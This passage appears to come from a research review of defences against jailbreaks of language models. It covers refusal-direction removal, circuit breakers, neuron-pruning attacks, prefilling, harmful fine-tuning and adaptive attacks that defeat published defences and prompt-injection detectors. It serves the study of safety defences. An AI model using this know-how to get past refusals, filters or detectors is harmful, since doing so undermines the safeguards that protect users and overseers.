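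Protection in the other direction was weaker. After training on suffixes or shifted embeddings, removing the refusal direction still succeeded on 37% to 67% of requests. Depth alone doesn't explain this, because latent adversarial training acts on the hidden states, yet removing the refusal direction from them still worked 45% of the time. On Mistral, training on suffixes also protected better against that attack than training on embeddings did. ReFAT's large advantage is on the attack it trains against, so the last row gives little evidence of how it would handle a different attack on the hidden states, such as one that uses another of the refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

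To see why the defence carries over to text attacks, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues took prompts that had jailbroken the models and reset the hidden states' component along the refusal direction to its usual value for plain harmful requests. Most of the jailbreaks then failed. They conclude that text attacks generally work by suppressing this component. The test can't quite establish that, because adding the refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so it might block a jailbreak that works another way. Some GCG suffixes still got past ReFAT by making the model answer in Italian or slang, which were rare in the example requests used to compute the direction.

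Sheshadri and colleagues lowered the success rates of text attacks by combining embedding-level and latent adversarial training. On Llama-3-8B, success rates fell from 19.7% to 0.9% for GCG, from 8.9% to 3.3% for PAIR, and from 48.8% to 6.8% for answer prefilling. They didn't test attacks on the embeddings or hidden states in this comparison, and the model later proved weak against those attacks. One possible reason is that the shifts applied during training were limited in size and affected four layers, while removing a direction from the hidden states changes every layer.

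Limiting the size of changes to embeddings gives little protection. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* examined successful attacks run without such a limit and found that the final embedding vectors had almost the same length and direction as the originals. The attacker can adjust thousands of coordinates, so small changes to many of them are apparently enough.

### Circuit breakers

The defences so far try to make the model refuse. Circuit breakers try to make it unable to continue a harmful answer, whatever got the answer started. Zou, Phan and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy on two sets of texts. On harmful texts, the new hidden state $h_{\text{new}}$ should become perpendicular to the old one. On ordinary texts it should stay where it was. The loss for the two sets is

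$$c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{new}},h_{\text{old}})\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_r\lVert h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}}\rVert,$$

where $c_s$ and $c_r$ set the balance. If the old state on a harmful text was $(3,4)$, for example, a new state of $(4,-3)$ brings the first loss to zero. The layers above then receive something they can't turn into the harmful answer, and the model tends to break off or write nonsense.

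In the first results, the defence appeared to protect the model at every level above the weights. On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, prefilling from 84.9% to 3.3%, an embedding attack from 80.4% to 9.6%, and an attack on hidden states from 91.2% to 8.7%. Scores on general tests barely changed.

About a month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) overturned the embedding result. Schwinn and Geisler improved the optimiser and starting point of the same attack, which raised its success to 51.7% on Llama-3-8B and 57.2% on Mistral-7B. When they counted the best of 20 answers per search, as in *Soft Prompt Threats*, both figures rose to 100%. The better search was therefore enough for about half of the requests, and the rest needed repeated tries. They also checked 20 answers per model by hand and found only one that the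 judge had wrongly counted as harmful.

Circuit breakers are also less effective against attacks on components. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) compares them with two defences against attackers who change the model's internals. Deep Refusal trains the model to refuse even without its refusal direction. The paper's own method finds the neurons that matter most for safety and switches off more and more of them during training, rewarding the model for refusing without them. It restores the neurons at the end. The table gives results on Llama-3-8B, with StrongREJECT scores from 0 to 1 for the two internal attacks.

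| Defence | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction removed | Ten kinds of text attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.75 | 48% | 5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.79 | 0.24 | 16% | 4% |
| Deep Refusal | 0.06 | 0.07 | 22% | 48% |
| Addition by Subtraction | 0.03 | 0.05 | 18% | 1% |

NeuroStrike, which prunes safety neurons, worked almost as well against models with circuit breakers as against models without them. The other two defences stopped NeuroStrike and also reduced text attacks, though no more than circuit breakers did. Deep Refusal achieved this partly by refusing too readily, and it also refused nearly half of a set of harmless requests.

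A control experiment on Gemma-2-2B suggests that the choice of neurons matters. Another pruning attack, TwinBreak, scored 0.71 on the undefended model, 0.50 after training with random neurons switched off, and 0.23 after training with the safety neurons switched off. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko let TwinBreak prune three times as many neurons, it still scored no more than 0.39 on any of the four defended models. This is only a mild adaptation of the attack, however. They didn't test strongly altering one neuron's activation to suppress refusal, as Kazemi and colleagues did, and their defence isn't meant to stop harmful fine-tuning.

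### The first few tokens of the answer

*Depth Charge* attributes the success of deep attacks to safety training that reaches only shallow levels of the model. The best evidence for shallow safety training comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), but in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* they use "deep" to describe a token's position in the answer, not a layer of the model, so the fiftieth token is deeper than the first.

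The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. That rate fell to 2.1% when experimenters started its answers with a short apology and refusal, because text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

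Suppose a harmful answer has the first token $h_1$ and the remainder $h_{>1}$. Its probability is

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. The probability of the rest, given that token, may stay near 1, in which case an attacker who gets the model to produce the first token will almost always get the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and found that their predictions differed far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it 42.1% of the time, and supplying 40 tokens raised this to 57.0%.

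If the safeguard sits in a response's opening words, this explains the success of shallow attacks at least as well as that of deep ones, because an attacker at any level can succeed by getting past those words. GCG optimises for a compliant opening, prefilling supplies one, and repeated sampling generates responses until one begins that way. Fine-tuning exploits the same weakness, since its early steps change the first tokens most. Six steps on harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. The finding doesn't suggest that targeting later layers or smaller components gives an attacker an advantage.

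Qi, Panda and colleagues then trained the model on examples of answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell below 5% at every prefill length tested. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another set of requests. Because GCG still sometimes worked, shallow refusal can't be the whole reason for its success. The retrained model also remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

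*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a different training method. This method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the twentieth and hundredth tokens of a harmful answer, and prefilling worked less often. A model may already have the information it needs to stop partway through a harmful answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer and read the hidden states at the marker. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly those states indicated harm. The hidden states at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal.

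### Resisting changes to the weights

Tamper-resistant training simulates fine-tuning attacks during training to find weights from which those attacks fail. This is harder than the other defences because the attacker can keep changing the weights and undo any property they have. The results so far are modest. TAR, one such method, left the model barely able to converse in Che and colleagues' tests, and fine-tuning still got past TAR's refusals half the time in Kuo and colleagues' tests.

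Slowing attackers down may be a more realistic aim than stopping them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that latent adversarial training made models relearn suppressed knowledge more slowly, so an attacker needs more examples to restore it.

A company that sells fine-tuning can defend its model much more easily, because it runs the training and can choose the loss. Qi, Panda and colleagues designed a loss that lets the later tokens of an answer change freely but holds the first five close to the original model's predictions. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% under the standard loss. The model still learned three ordinary tasks, though it scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% on school mathematics. Nobody can impose this loss on a person who has downloaded the weights, so fine-tuning on the same harmful examples is much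 more likely to succeed there.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the low success rates above come from attacks that predate the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) chose an attack to suit each of 12 published defences, with few limits on computation. They used gradient search, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes, and reinforcement learning, which trains the attacker model on the scores its prompts receive. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, and all the attacks, both automated and human, reached the target model as text.

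The original reported success rates for attacks on most of the 12 defences were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Ten of the defences mainly concern prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads for another user. This differs from jailbreaking, but attackers search for effective text in much the same way.

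The other two are jailbreak defences. RPO adds an optimised text to every prompt to strengthen refusal, and the attack trained by reinforcement learning beat it on 98% of HarmBench requests. Even against ready-made attacks, Luo and Han found that RPO reduced success by only 2%. Circuit breakers are the more important target, and the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against them on 100% of HarmBench requests. In the original tests, PAIR's success rate against the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B was 7.5%.

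Text and embedding attacks have both reached 100% success on circuit-breaker models. The embedding attack probably needed far less computation, but the apparent gap between the two in early results reflected how hard people had tried. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge error is unlikely to explain their success.

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient search over tokens unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself, so gradients were not the attackers' main advantage. On a selection of the prompt-injection tests, the human participants together broke every case, while the evolutionary search broke 69%. This comparison gives the humans an advantage because it combines the successes of hundreds of people.

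The evolutionary search also got past separate filters, evading three of four prompt-injection detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. After every try, it received the detector's confidence score, which a user of a hosted service would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they stop careless attackers.

### The same weights behind a service

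A hosted model sits inside a system that the company controls. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the request passes the input filter, the model complies, and the answer passes the output filter:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{input passes})\;P(\text{model complies}\mid\text{input passes})\;P(\text{output passes}\mid\text{model complies}).$$

If these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a single try succeeds 3% of the time. An attacker who runs the same weights on his own machine can skip the filters, which raises his chance to at least about 50%, the model's own failure rate. Cai and colleagues write that filters can mitigate attacks even by someone with full access to the model, but this holds only if that person can't remove the filters. An attacker with the weights doesn't need a clever prompt either, since he can fine-tune the refusals away, as Jain and colleagues pointed out in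 2023.

An attack that works on a hosted system only 3% of the time would still have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. But the company sees the failed attempts and can tighten the filters for the account or close it, which it can't do when someone attacks a downloaded model. Luo and Han mention such account-level filtering at Anthropic as one reason tests of hosted models are hard to repeat.

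Newer hosted models seem to take more effort to jailbreak. With five tries per request, the DAN role-play succeeded on 95% of requests to Vicuna, none of those to GPT-4o and 1% of those to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it did worse than making the plain request five times. A template that breaks the request up inside another task, with 36 tries per request, succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. In pilot runs on the strongest hosted models of 2026, the published attacks almost never succeeded.

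Luo and Han attribute this to the companies' internal safety mechanisms. The pilot runs can't separate the effects of better refusal training from those of better filters, because an outsider sees only the final answer. The runs also used ready-made, single-message attacks with limited tries, and circuit breakers looked nearly as strong under similar conditions before anyone adapted attacks to them. For a hosted model, the number of queries, accounts and expert hours a successful attack takes is therefore more informative than the success rate of a fixed set of prompts. If a company released the same model's weights, attackers would need few of these resources, even though its refusal training would be just as deep.
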